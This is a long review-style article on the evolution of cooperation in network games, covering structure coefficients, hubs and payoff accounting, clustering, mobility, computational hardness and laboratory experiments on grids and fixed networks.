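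The single star and the joined stars have different degree distributions: the single star has one hub with 99 neighbours, and the joined stars have two hubs with 50 each. The approximation by Fotouhi and colleagues, which uses only the number of players and their degrees, correctly gives no threshold for the single star. For the joined stars it gives a threshold of about 3.0, but the correct value is 2.54.

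Even the complete list of degrees does not determine b*. Allen and colleagues found networks of six players with the same degrees but different thresholds. For example, two different trees have the degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. In the first, the player with three neighbours is connected to one player with no other neighbours and two players with one other neighbour each. In the second, the player with three neighbours is connected to two players with no other neighbours and to one end of a chain of three players. Solving the equations gives a b* of 3.02 for the first tree and 3.11 for the second.

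The difference between the trees is small, but it shows that the arrangement of links matters even without triangles. For larger networks, Allen and colleagues computed b* for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated with ten methods. On 71% of them, selection favours cooperation if b/c is high enough. Every positive b* was above the mean degree, unlike on the linked stars, and b* varied widely among networks with the same mean degree.

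In large networks without dominant hubs, the threshold b* is usually close to the mean degree, but it also depends on how often each player updates. According to an approximation in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, b* is below the mean degree if, in each linked pair, the player with more neighbours updates less often, and above it if that player updates more often.

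The answer for a real population can also depend on how its links are defined and weighted. Allen and colleagues examined records of grouping among zebras and among wild asses. If a link joins any two animals that were ever seen together, the networks are dense and behave like well-mixed populations. The same populations can favour cooperation if the animals' preferred companions count much more than the rest.

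### From the donation game to other games

One number per network also settles the comparison between cooperation and defection in every other two-strategy game. This number is the structure coefficient, σ. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

T − S < σ.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, b* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so each can be calculated from the other. For regular networks, σ is ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N), which approaches (k + 1)/(k − 1) in a large population.

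| Network of 100 players | σ |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 |
| One star | 1 |
| Regular, eight neighbours | 1.24 |
| Regular, four neighbours | 1.61 |
| Two stars, hubs linked | 2.30 |
| Ring | 2.92 |

In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, T − S is 1.2, so weak selection favours defection on the complete network and the star, and cooperation on the other four networks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.5 and T = 1.5, T − S is 2, so it favours cooperation only on the joined stars and the ring. Cooperation never succeeds on the star in the donation game, but it is favoured there in any game where T − S is below 1, including many Stag Hunts and Snowdrift games.

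The coefficient does not determine whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. The two tests agree in the donation game but can differ in other games. For the 1/N test on large regular networks, pair approximation gives a condition that depends on S and T separately. With four neighbours, it is 25 + 23S > 13T. In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, the left side is 11.2 and the right side is 2.6, so a lone cooperator's chance is above 1/N, whereas in a large well-mixed population it is below 1/N.

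An exact version of this test has to trace three ancestral lines instead of two. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives it for any network. Two lines are enough for the donation game because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from that player and each neighbour.

### Equal degrees, different answers

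Even on regular networks, the population size and the number of neighbours do not always determine the threshold b*, for example when several players cooperate at the start. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, derived b* for any starting arrangement. If the cooperators start in random places, b* is the same as for a single cooperator, however many there are. If someone chooses their places, b* can change, and starting with more cooperators does not always help cooperation.

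Chen and colleagues give an example with nine players who have four neighbours each. Weak selection favours a single cooperator there only if b/c is above 28, and it doesn't favour one arrangement of several cooperators at any b/c. On another network, selection never favours a single cooperator, but it favours a particular group of cooperators if b/c is above 42.

Starting arrangements matter less in larger populations. On a 10 by 10 grid with four neighbours per player, b* is 4.26 if one player cooperates at the start and 4.07 if five adjacent rows do. As the population grows, b* approaches k for every arrangement. If birth comes first, no arrangement on a regular network favours cooperation.

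Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit–to–cost ratios*, calculated structure coefficients for populations of 8 to 14 players, on up to 10,000 regular networks for each combination of size and degree. With a single cooperator, all networks of the same size and degree gave the same coefficient. With two or more, the coefficient varied between these networks, and the range was generally widest when half the players cooperated.

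Games played in groups are another exception. In a public goods game on a network, each player forms a group with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute 1 to every group they belong to, and each group multiplies its fund by r and divides it equally among its members. With eight neighbours, a group has nine members, so each contribution returns less than 1 to the contributor if r is below 9.

A player's payoff now depends on people two steps away, because it shares groups with them. The payoff of a competitor, itself two steps away, therefore depends on players up to four steps from the cooperator. So t₄ enters the condition, and with it the chance that a walk returns after three steps, which requires a triangle. Working through the condition for a large regular network gives a critical r of

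(k + 1)²/(k + 3 + (k − 1)C),

where C is the clustering coefficient. For eight neighbours, this is 5.8 on the grid, where C is 3/7, and 7.4 on a random regular network, where C is close to zero. The two networks have the same threshold in the donation game, but the grid is clearly better for public goods. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, point out that pair approximation misses this effect because it leaves triangles out.

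### How weak, how large and how isolated?

The exact results hold in the limit of very weak selection. Allen and colleagues simulated 100 players on four types of network with unequal degrees, where cooperating lowered a player's fitness by 2.5%, and found that the calculated thresholds were still accurate. For stronger selection, earlier work had shown that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

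Stronger selection can also change the kind of outcome. Wang and colleagues show this on a 100 by 100 grid under the death-birth rule with T = 1.7 and S = 0. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifts quickly to a single strategy, while at 0.1 cooperators and defectors coexist in a fluctuating pattern.

The exact method needs an equation for every pair of players, which limits the population size it can handle in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 players, and the largest population with published exact results has about 5,000. The same laptop can simulate a grid of 160,000 players.

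The theory also assumes that players change strategy only by copying. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, study players who often switch for reasons unrelated to the game. Otherwise a player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies it according to the noisy rule that Vukov and colleagues used. If outside influence is frequent and selection weak, cooperators are in the majority on average when

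T − S < (κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where κ is the average of two numbers, the mean degree and the mean degree of a player's neighbours. Two summary statistics are then enough for any network, and no coalescence times are needed.

More neighbours now make cooperation easier. The limit on T − S is 0.60 for four neighbours, 0.78 for eight, 0.92 for the two joined stars, 0.96 for the single star and 0.98 for the complete network of 100. This is almost the reverse of the order under the death-birth rule. All of these limits are below 1, but T − S is always above 1 in the donation game, so no network gives cooperators the majority in that game.

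Part of the reversal comes from the copying rule, since comparing oneself with one neighbour never favours cooperation on regular networks, even when outside influence is rare. But Mittal and colleagues found that, under this same rule, selection could favour cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma on networks with very unequal degrees when outside influence was rare, though not when it was frequent.

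The game may also change from round to round. Zhang and colleagues had each pair play the donation game in some rounds and Snowdrift in others, at random. On a star, any share of Snowdrift rounds, however small, makes b* finite. On a complete network of 100 players, b* becomes positive once Snowdrift makes up more than about 1.5% of the rounds.

Wang and colleagues sort such extensions by how much of the mathematics has to be redone. A new network only requires solving the existing equations again. A new game changes which coalescence times enter the condition; the public goods game, for example, adds t₄. A new rule for how players change strategy requires deriving the condition from the beginning. Recent studies have done this for networks whose links change over time and for players who judge their payoffs against their own aspirations.

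## How well do degree, hubs and clustering predict cooperation?

Mean degree predicts cooperation fairly well when players average their payoffs and copy others with some noise. Hubs and clustering are less reliable predictors. Hubs can make cooperation dominant or give it no advantage, depending on how players count their payoffs. More clustering can raise or lower cooperation, depending on how many players cooperate at the start.

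### How neighbours come to copy a cooperating hub

In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Santos and Pacheco simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma (with S = 0) and Snowdrift on Barabási–Albert networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours. Players added up their payoffs and used the replicator rule to update their strategies. Cooperation dominated across the whole parameter range of both games. It was weaker when Santos and Pacheco reduced the correlations between linked players that arise from the way these networks grow, so the result depended on more than the degree distribution.

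Neighbours copy a hub because it earns so much, whichever strategy it plays. Suppose T is 1.5 and a hub has 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators. Each neighbour has four neighbours, two of which cooperate. The hub earns 50 if it cooperates and 75 if it defects, while a cooperating neighbour earns 2 and a defecting neighbour earns 3. In this version of the replicator rule, the copying probability is the payoff difference divided by T times the larger of the two degrees, which is 150 here. When a neighbour compares itself with the hub, a defector copies a cooperating hub with probability 47/150, or 31%, and a cooperator copies a defecting hub with probability 73/150, or 49%.

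After that, the cooperating hub gains cooperating neighbours, so its score rises towards 100. The defecting hub turns the cooperators it exploits into defectors, and once it has only ten cooperating neighbours left, it earns 15. If it then compares its score with that of a cooperating hub with 90 cooperating neighbours, it switches to cooperation with probability 75/150, or 50%. Cooperation spreads from hub to hub, and from each hub to the players around it.

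Later studies differ on how much inequality in degrees is best. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that more unequal degrees favoured cooperation in all the dilemmas they studied. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found the best results between the two extremes. According to Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, unequal degrees alone cannot sustain cooperation when the mean degree is high, and players must also be able to change their links.

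### Adding, averaging and paying for links

The hub's advantage comes from adding up payoffs. The table uses the example above, with T = 1.5, and compares a cooperating hub with a defecting neighbour under four ways of counting payoffs.

| How players count payoffs | Cooperating hub (50 of 100 neighbours cooperate) | Defecting neighbour (2 of 4 cooperate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 |
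| Sum, with a cost of 0.6 per link | −10 | 0.6 |
| Sum, with 1 added to every payoff | 150 | 7 |

With averaged payoffs, the hub earns less than the defector beside it, so the defector has no reason to copy it. Averaging also exposes hubs to defectors with a single link. A defector whose only neighbour is a cooperating hub earns an average of 1.5, while no cooperator can average more than 1. Maciejewski and colleagues found that averaging can eliminate the advantage of networks with unequal degrees. These networks supported more cooperation than regular ones when players interacted rarely, but almost the same amount when players interacted often.

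Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, argued that even a fairly small cost for maintaining each link is enough to cancel the benefit of hubs. For example, a hub with 100 links and a cost of 0.6 for each earns a positive payoff only if more than 60% of its neighbours cooperate. Otherwise, players with few links earn more, and the hub copies them. On a regular network, every player has the same total cost, so the cost doesn't affect who copies whom.

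Adding a cost per link is the same as subtracting a constant from every payoff. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, tested such shifts in Snowdrift on networks of 4,900 players with a mean degree of 4. When they lowered every payoff by 1, scale-free networks had less cooperation than a grid. When they raised every payoff by 1, scale-free networks did little better than random networks. The results also varied widely from run to run, probably because hubs now earn a lot whatever their neighbours do. A hub surrounded by 100 defectors still collects at least 100 from the added constant, so its neighbours keep copying whichever strategy it happened to start with.

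The choice of zero in the payoff table therefore matters on these networks. If players add up their payoffs, an interaction that pays 0 is worth the same as no interaction. Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount that a player can guarantee itself by playing safe, so that adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the safe choice and guarantees the payoff for mutual defection. When that payoff is 0, their measure equals the ordinary sum, and hubs keep their advantage. Over their wider range of Prisoner's Dilemmas, scale-free networks still had more cooperation than random ones, but the gain was smaller than with ordinary sums.

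Luthi and colleagues also object to the copying rule in the 2005 simulations, because dividing by the larger degree protects hubs. When S = 0, a cooperator whose neighbours all defect and earn 3T each switches to defection with certainty if it has three neighbours, with probability 1/2 if it has six, and with probability 3% if it has 100. A cooperating hub that earns nothing can therefore keep its strategy for dozens of rounds, which gives some neighbours time to become cooperators by other routes.

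Hubs can also benefit from how cooperators pay their costs. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares two kinds of cooperator in a game where each pair of players shares a common fund. One kind contributes the full cost in every game, while the other divides a single amount evenly among its neighbours. On scale-free networks, cooperators could dominate when they paid the full cost in every game, but they were far more successful when they divided a single cost.

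For example, suppose each pair's fund grows by half before the two players split it, so a player who contributes 1 gets 0.75 of it back. Suppose also that all 100 neighbours of a hub cooperate. If everyone contributes 1 in every game, the hub receives 75 from its neighbours and loses 25 on its own contributions. If each player instead divides a total of 1 equally among its games, and the neighbours have four links each, the hub receives 18.75 and loses only 0.25. Defecting would raise the hub's income by half in the first case but by just over 1% in the second.

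### What mutation does to hubs

If a cooperating hub switches to defection by chance, it earns the highest payoff in a neighbourhood of cooperators, and many of them copy it. In *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) tested how much such switches matter by simulating about 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4, in a game with S = 1 − T. In each update, a player compared itself with one neighbour under the noisy copying rule and then switched strategy with a small probability m.

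| Network, with summed payoffs | Start | No mutation | m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 20% or 80% cooperators | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Grid | 20% or 80% cooperators | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Scale-free | 20% cooperators | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Scale-free | 80% cooperators | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Ichinose and colleagues conclude that mutation always harms cooperation and that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable. The second row from the bottom contradicts the first claim, since mutation more than doubled the average there. Without mutation, each of these runs ended with either all cooperators or none, and most with none, whereas mutation kept bringing cooperators back.

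The second claim is also hard to judge from these numbers because the rows differ in more than the network. On the scale-free network, T was 1.25 and copying was very noisy, while on the other two networks T was 1.005 and players nearly always copied the higher scorer. The rows do show that a mutation rate of 1% can end nearly complete cooperation in a population with hubs.

### The same degrees, different outcomes

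Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, kept every player's degree fixed and changed only who is linked to whom. They started from Barabási–Albert networks with 1,024 players and a mean degree of 4, and repeatedly swapped the ends of two links. They described the rewired networks with an index that is high when hubs are linked to hubs. The index multiplies the degrees of the two players on each link, adds up these products, and divides the total by the largest sum possible with the same degrees. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99 in the rewired networks.

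On each network, half the players started as cooperators. Players added up their payoffs, with S = 0 and T between 1 and 2, and used the same copying rule as Santos and Pacheco. After 10,000 rounds, Nath and colleagues averaged the fraction of cooperators over another 1,000. Cooperation was highest when the index was between 0.35 and 0.45 and lower on both sides, although at low T it also stayed high on networks with a lower index. The degree sequence, the full list of everyone's degrees, therefore does not determine the cooperation level, even when all the networks are scale-free.

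Nath and colleagues defined hubs as players whose degree was more than one standard deviation above the mean, so every network had the same number of hubs. At T = 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs peaked at an index of 0.4, and most hubs defected when the index was high.

They attribute this to links between hubs. If two linked hubs have five neighbours each and everyone cooperates except one of the hubs, then at T = 1.01 the defecting hub earns 5.05 and the cooperating hub earns 4. If the cooperating hub compares itself with the defecting one, it switches to defection with probability 1.05/5.05, or 21%, which matches the value Nath and colleagues report for one of their small example networks.

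But links between hubs also let a defecting hub copy a cooperating one, as in the example with 100 neighbours. Which way the copying goes depends on timing, because defecting hubs earn more early on, when every hub has a mixed neighbourhood, and cooperating hubs earn more once the hubs' neighbours have copied them. A hub with only one other hub among 100 neighbours rarely compares itself with that hub, so the neighbourhoods have time to change first. If a third of its neighbours are hubs, it makes such comparisons early and often. This may explain why cooperation is lower when the index is high and when it is so low that hubs are rarely linked.

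Nath and colleagues' own results suggest that assortativity matters a lot, although they conclude that it may matter less than researchers had thought. When all degrees are fixed, assortativity is a linear function of their index, so if cooperation depends strongly on the index, it also depends strongly on assortativity. The relationship between assortativity and cooperation isn't a straight line, and a study that compared only two values of assortativity could find that it helps, harms or has no effect.

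### Predicting where cooperation shifts

Zhuk, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting transitions in cooperation levels from network connectivity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They use a network's degrees to predict the payoffs at which the cooperation level changes sharply. Their method extends the thresholds that Durán and Mulet found for regular networks to networks with any list of degrees.

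In the donation game with averaged payoffs, a cooperator earns bx_C − c and a defector earns bx_D, where x_C and x_D are the fractions of their neighbours who cooperate. The two earn the same when b/c = 1/(x_C − x_D). A player with three neighbours can only have a fraction of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a player with five neighbours can only have a multiple of 1/5. The players' degrees therefore limit the values of b/c at which the higher earner can switch between a cooperator and a defector. For example, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours out of three and a defector with two out of five tie at b/c = 1/(2/3 − 2/5) = 3.75.

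Zhuk and colleagues simulated 600 players who copied their best-scoring neighbour with a probability that rose with the payoff difference. When half the players had three neighbours and half had five, cooperation changed mainly at b/c = 3, 3.75 and 5, all of which are on the list. In most of their simulations, players could cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. This makes the list longer, but the changes still occurred at values on it.

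Any sharp change in cooperation occurs at a listed value, but at many listed values nothing happens. The list also grows quickly with the largest degree. In the game with S = 0, the candidates are all the ratios of two whole numbers up to the largest degree. If nobody has more than five neighbours, there are four candidates between T = 1 and T = 2 (5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3). If the largest degree is 20, there are 63, and almost any observed change will be close to one of them. Zhuk and colleagues therefore count how often each value would arise from the degrees in the network. The most frequent values matched the visible steps on both random and scale-free networks.

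They also rewired networks in which 300 players had two neighbours and 300 had three, changing the assortativity without changing any player's degree. The cooperation curves differed clearly, especially when players linked mostly to others of their own degree. One of the candidates, b/c = 6, comes from comparing a half with a third, which hardly anyone does when there are few links between players with two neighbours and players with three.

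The two studies do not conflict. Nath and colleagues measured how high cooperation is on networks with identical degrees. Zhuk and colleagues predicted the payoffs at which it might jump, and their rewiring experiment also showed that identical degrees can lead to different levels. The settings also differ, because Zhuk and colleagues mostly averaged payoffs, which removes the hubs' advantage. When they used the game with S = 0 and made the copying probability equal to the normalised payoff difference, much as Nath and colleagues did, cooperation changed smoothly and most of the jumps disappeared. Their claim to estimate the outcome "without the need of actually playing the game" therefore holds for where the jumps occur under rules with little noise, but not for the cooperation level.

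### How far does mean degree go?

In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, Iyer and Killingback (2016) varied mean degree, degree inequality, clustering and assortativity in networks of 10,000 players. Each comparison between players used the payoff from a single game with a random neighbour, so hubs did not earn more by playing more games. They compared networks using a cooperation index, the cooperation level averaged over all values of c/b from 0 to 1. This index is 0 for the donation game in a well-mixed population.

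Mean degree was the main predictor of cooperation in the donation game. Nearly everyone cooperated when b/c was above k − 1, where k is the mean degree, and nearly everyone defected when it was below, so the index was about 1/(k − 1). Among networks with the same mean degree, random regular networks had the highest index and scale-free networks the lowest, whereas summed payoffs produce the reverse order. Raising the clustering coefficient of scale-free networks from 0 to 0.5 had almost no effect. Networks that were clearly assortative supported somewhat more cooperation than neutral ones.

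The rule also held reasonably well on four real networks. The last column below gives 1/(k − 1).

| Network | Mean degree | Clustering | Assortativity | Predicted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors, high-energy physics | 5.3 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Internet | 5.4 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| Co-authors, astrophysics | 23.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 47.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

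The first two networks differ greatly in clustering and have opposite assortativity, yet both had appreciable cooperation. The two groups of co-authors have nearly the same clustering and assortativity, but only the sparser one had much cooperation.

The threshold is puzzling because cooperation is never favoured on regular networks under weak selection when players compare themselves with one neighbour. But the theory does give a threshold of k − 1 if players never play against the neighbour they compare themselves with. A cooperator then has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector does, which is worth b/(k − 1) per game and exceeds the cost when b/c is above k − 1. Iyer and Killingback's description of the model does not exclude that neighbour, but their simulation results are consistent with excluding it. Their finding that mean degree matters most is therefore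 more reliable than the exact threshold.

In Snowdrift, the index was above its well-mixed value of 0.61 on all four real networks, and much higher on the two sparse ones. On the artificial networks, cooperation fell towards the well-mixed level as the mean degree rose. Clustering again made almost no difference.

### Clustering can help and harm on the same network

Clustering had a large effect on cooperation in the simulations in *The topological issues of cooperation* (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, 2011), where players used unconditional imitation and S was 1 − T. All players in a network had the same degree, which was four, six or eight. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman started from a grid or a ring and swapped links until the network had the clustering coefficient they wanted.

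When half the players cooperated at the start, the fully ordered networks had more cooperation than the fully random ones. In between, cooperation often fell and then rose again as clustering increased, and it always did on networks made from a ring. Rewiring a few links of a ring lowered cooperation abruptly. A cluster of cooperators on a ring can grow only at its two ends, so a few rewired links on each side can stop it.

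Networks made from rings also had less cooperation than networks made from grids at the same T, degree and clustering, except when clustering was so low that both were practically random. So under unconditional imitation, degree and clustering coefficient together do not determine the level of cooperation, even in regular networks.

When only 10% of players cooperated at the start, clustering had two opposite effects. Cooperators died out in more runs on ordered networks than on random ones, but when they survived, cooperation was again higher on ordered networks.

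The difference comes from the size of the smallest cluster of cooperators that can grow. When everyone has eight neighbours and T is below 8/7, a cluster of three cooperators always dies out on the grid, while a 2 by 2 square grows. Each member of the square earns 3 + 5S, or 8 − 5T, and the defectors around it earn at most 2T. On the random network, three cooperators in a row are enough. The middle one earns 2 + 6S, or 8 − 6T, and each defector next to the row earns T. The limit is the same in both cases because 8 − 5T exceeds 2T, and 8 − 6T exceeds T, exactly when T is below 8/7.

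With 1,000 players and 10% cooperators, the random network starts with about 28 rows of three cooperators. Each player has eight neighbours, who form 28 pairs, and a player and a given pair of neighbours all cooperate with probability 1/1,000. On the grid, a given place holds a square of four cooperators with probability 1/10,000, so the chance of at least one square at the start is about 10%. When half the players cooperate, squares are common and the grid no longer has this disadvantage.

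Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that such estimates are too optimistic, because nearby cooperators can destroy a cluster, as in Segovia-Martin's simulations. They also tested a noisier rule, under which players copy others in proportion to payoff. Ordered networks were again better for cooperation when half the players cooperated at the start and T was at most 1.15, and random networks were better when 10% did.

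*Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) starts from the idea that high clustering in a scale-free network implies an underlying metric space, in which each player has a position and nearby players tend to be linked. In its simulations, cooperators formed clusters in this space and could survive there, much as they do on a grid. A clustering coefficient does not measure where those clusters can form. Nath and colleagues found that as their index rose, cooperating hubs became steadily more clustered and cooperation fell, with hub clustering highest and cooperation lowest at an index of 0.99.

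### Ranking many statistics at once

In simulations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on 21 small networks, modularity, which measures how strongly a network divides into communities, predicted cooperation better than mean degree, clustering, path length or the length of the shortest loop. Nearly all the networks had 24 players, and they ranged from a ring to a complete network. Each player had one probability of cooperating on the first move, another after the opponent had cooperated and a third after the opponent had defected, and copied these probabilities from successful neighbours.

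The ranking comes from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that vary most. The top combination accounted for 83% of the variation, and modularity aligned with it almost perfectly. All three probabilities of cooperating rose with modularity and fell with mean degree and clustering. The probability of cooperating after a defection changed most, and was about 2.4 times as high on the most modular network as on the complete one.

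Two combinations together captured 96% of the variation, but this figure does not measure predictive accuracy, because the analysis included the outcomes along with the network statistics and made no forecasts for new networks. Among networks this small, the modular ones are also the sparse ones, since a complete network has no communities and a tree has many. With 21 cases, the method cannot separate the effect of communities on cooperation from the effect of having few neighbours. Experiments that change the communities while holding degrees fixed, such as the shuffling of the email and PGP networks, are better evidence of whether communities matter.

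Ichinose and colleagues tested a forecast against outcomes, using a method that Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos introduced in 2012. It runs many simulations and records, for each number of cooperators, how much more likely that number is to rise than to fall. The method predicts growth where this difference is positive. The result is a single curve that describes the network as if it were a well-mixed population playing a different game. On the scale-free network with T = 1.25, for example, the curve resembled a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 40% cooperators if players added up their payoffs, and 92% if they averaged them.

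The forecasts were accurate on regular networks. On the random network, for example, the predicted 58% cooperators matched the simulations. On the scale-free network with summed payoffs, the method predicted that a population starting with 20% cooperators would lose them all. This happened in 407 of 500 runs (81%), but the other 93 ended in full cooperation. With 1% mutation, the method predicted 14% cooperators and the simulations gave 48%. Ichinose and colleagues explain that the curve accounts for the number of cooperators but not their degrees, and that 200 cooperators that include the main hubs do much better than 200 that do not.

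This method needs simulations of the same game on the same network to draw the curve, so even where it succeeds, it does not predict cooperation from structure.

### When players can move

Network structure loses most of its influence on cooperation at a fairly low mean degree if players can move away from defectors. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2023) models 50 players, each with a home on the network. At each of ten steps before reproducing, players stay or walk to a neighbouring place, and everyone in the same place plays a public goods game. Players tend to leave groups with many defectors and stay with cooperators, and each move lowers their payoff.

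Erovenko and Broom compared the chance that a single new cooperator or defector takes over with the neutral chance of 1/50. On a complete network, selection favoured cooperators when the penalty for moving was small and opposed a takeover by either type when it was large. On a ring, selection favoured defectors when the penalty was large, and on a star, cooperators never had a clear advantage. Cooperation therefore did best on the complete network, which is the well-mixed case. Players who stay in place usually cooperate more when they have few neighbours, but a cooperator that can leave an exploited group benefits from having many places to go.

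They then tested four kinds of random network and noted the mean degree at and above which the outcome matched that of the complete network for every cost of movement.

| Network | Mean degree at which results match | Clustering at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 6.0 | 0.09 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Barabási–Albert | 10.6 | 0.33 |
| Small-world (10% of links rewired) | 12.0 | 0.53 |

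The type of network affected the direction of selection only below these values, although the probabilities still differed slightly above them. These thresholds depend on the topology and double from the first row to the last. With only 50 players, a mean degree of 10 links each player to a fifth of the population on average. Erovenko and Broom could not test larger networks because a project of this size took about six months on a computing cluster, so it remains open whether the limit stays near ten in a population of thousands.

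### Why no quick formula can be right for every network

Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can compute a newcomer's exact chance of taking over for every combination of network, payoff table and starting position. A method is fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

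The result concerns selection of any strength. Under weak selection, the exact method for the donation game is fast because it needs only one equation per pair of players, or 4,950 for 100 players. When selection is strong, a player's chances depend on the strategies of everyone around it, and the direct method needs one equation for each possible arrangement of cooperators and defectors, or 2^100 (about 10^30) for 100 players.

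A problem with a large number of possible arrangements may still have a shortcut. Hardness proofs address this by showing how to turn any puzzle from a famously difficult class into an instance of the problem, here a network with payoffs, so that solving the instance solves the puzzle. A fast method for the takeover problem would then solve all those puzzles quickly too. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

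Mean degree, clustering and assortativity are all quick to compute, so a simple formula that used them to give the exact outcome for every network and game would be a fast way to calculate it. The counterexamples above already rule out such a formula for these three statistics, without any assumption. The theorem extends this conclusion to every other statistic that is quick to compute.

The hardness result does not rule out formulas that are nearly always right. A problem counts as hard if every fast method fails on some inputs, and those inputs may be networks that nobody would meet in practice. The approximation by Fotouhi and colleagues was very close to the exact threshold on ten families of random networks, though it fails for two groups connected by a short chain.

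Simulation can still give good estimates. If a researcher runs a process 10,000 times and counts the takeovers, the estimated chance is usually within one percentage point of the true one, however complicated the network is. This fails when each run takes too long, as can happen in Snowdrift, where a mixture of cooperators and defectors can last for a time that grows exponentially with the population. It also fails when the chance is tiny. If a newcomer succeeds three times in a million, 10,000 runs will probably show no takeovers, just as they would if takeover were impossible. Neither problem arises for a mutant with a constant advantage on a network with two-way links, because its chance of takeover is not tiny and the time to takeover never grows exponentially.

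## Does network structure change how much people cooperate in experiments?

Most experiments have found that people on a fixed network cooperate about as much as people whose neighbours change every round. The main exception is a set of experiments on rings, where cooperation stayed stable if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was higher than the number of neighbours.

Experimenters use two kinds of comparison group. Some reshuffle the players after every round, so that each player keeps the same number of neighbours but seldom meets the same ones twice. This is the usual substitute for a well-mixed population, but it also stops players from reciprocating what a neighbour did in the last round. So if people cooperate more with fixed neighbours, the cause may be reciprocity rather than the clusters that matter in simulations. Other experimenters compare one fixed network with another, so that players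 can always reciprocate and only the pattern of links differs.

### Grids of 16 and 169 people

In 2010 Arne Traulsen and colleagues had 400 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of 16, each on a 4 by 4 grid whose edges wrapped around. In each of 25 rounds, players chose one move against all four neighbours, then saw those neighbours' moves and scores. The benefit of cooperating was three times its cost. In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout, while in the other ten everyone moved to a random place after every round.

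Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, compared cooperation among players with fixed and changing neighbours. Cooperation declined in both treatments but remained substantial, and neither its level nor the speed of its decline differed significantly between them. Median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. The comparison is fairly clean, because each treatment used different people and the experiment had 25 independent groups. However, a grid of 16 players leaves little room for clusters.

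In a second experiment, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*) copied Nowak and May's set-up as closely as they could, placing 169 students on a larger, 13 by 13 grid with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0, so T was 1.43 and S was 0. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with reshuffling, then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours again.

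Cooperation began above 50% and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off. It stayed near 20% during the reshuffled rounds. When the neighbours became fixed again, it recovered to 32% but soon fell back to roughly the level of the reshuffled rounds. The students apparently tried and failed to re-establish cooperation once they could meet the same people again. Because the same students played all three parts, experience may explain some of the differences between the parts. There was also only one independent group.

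Grujić and colleagues also simulated unconditional imitation on the same grid with the same payoffs. Depending on the starting conditions, cooperation either disappeared or became nearly universal, and it never ended near the level the students reached.

### Five networks with the same number of neighbours

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared different fixed networks and had no reshuffled group. They recruited players online for a public goods game in which each of 24 players had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and their five neighbours.

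The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it, to a random regular network. Their clustering coefficients ranged from 1 to 0.09. All five networks looked the same to the players, since each player saw only five neighbours.

Over 23 games, contributions declined almost identically on every network and did not differ significantly between networks in any round. Most networks had only three or four games, so a small effect could have been missed, but a large effect of clustering, like the one in the simulations with unconditional imitation, would probably have been detected.

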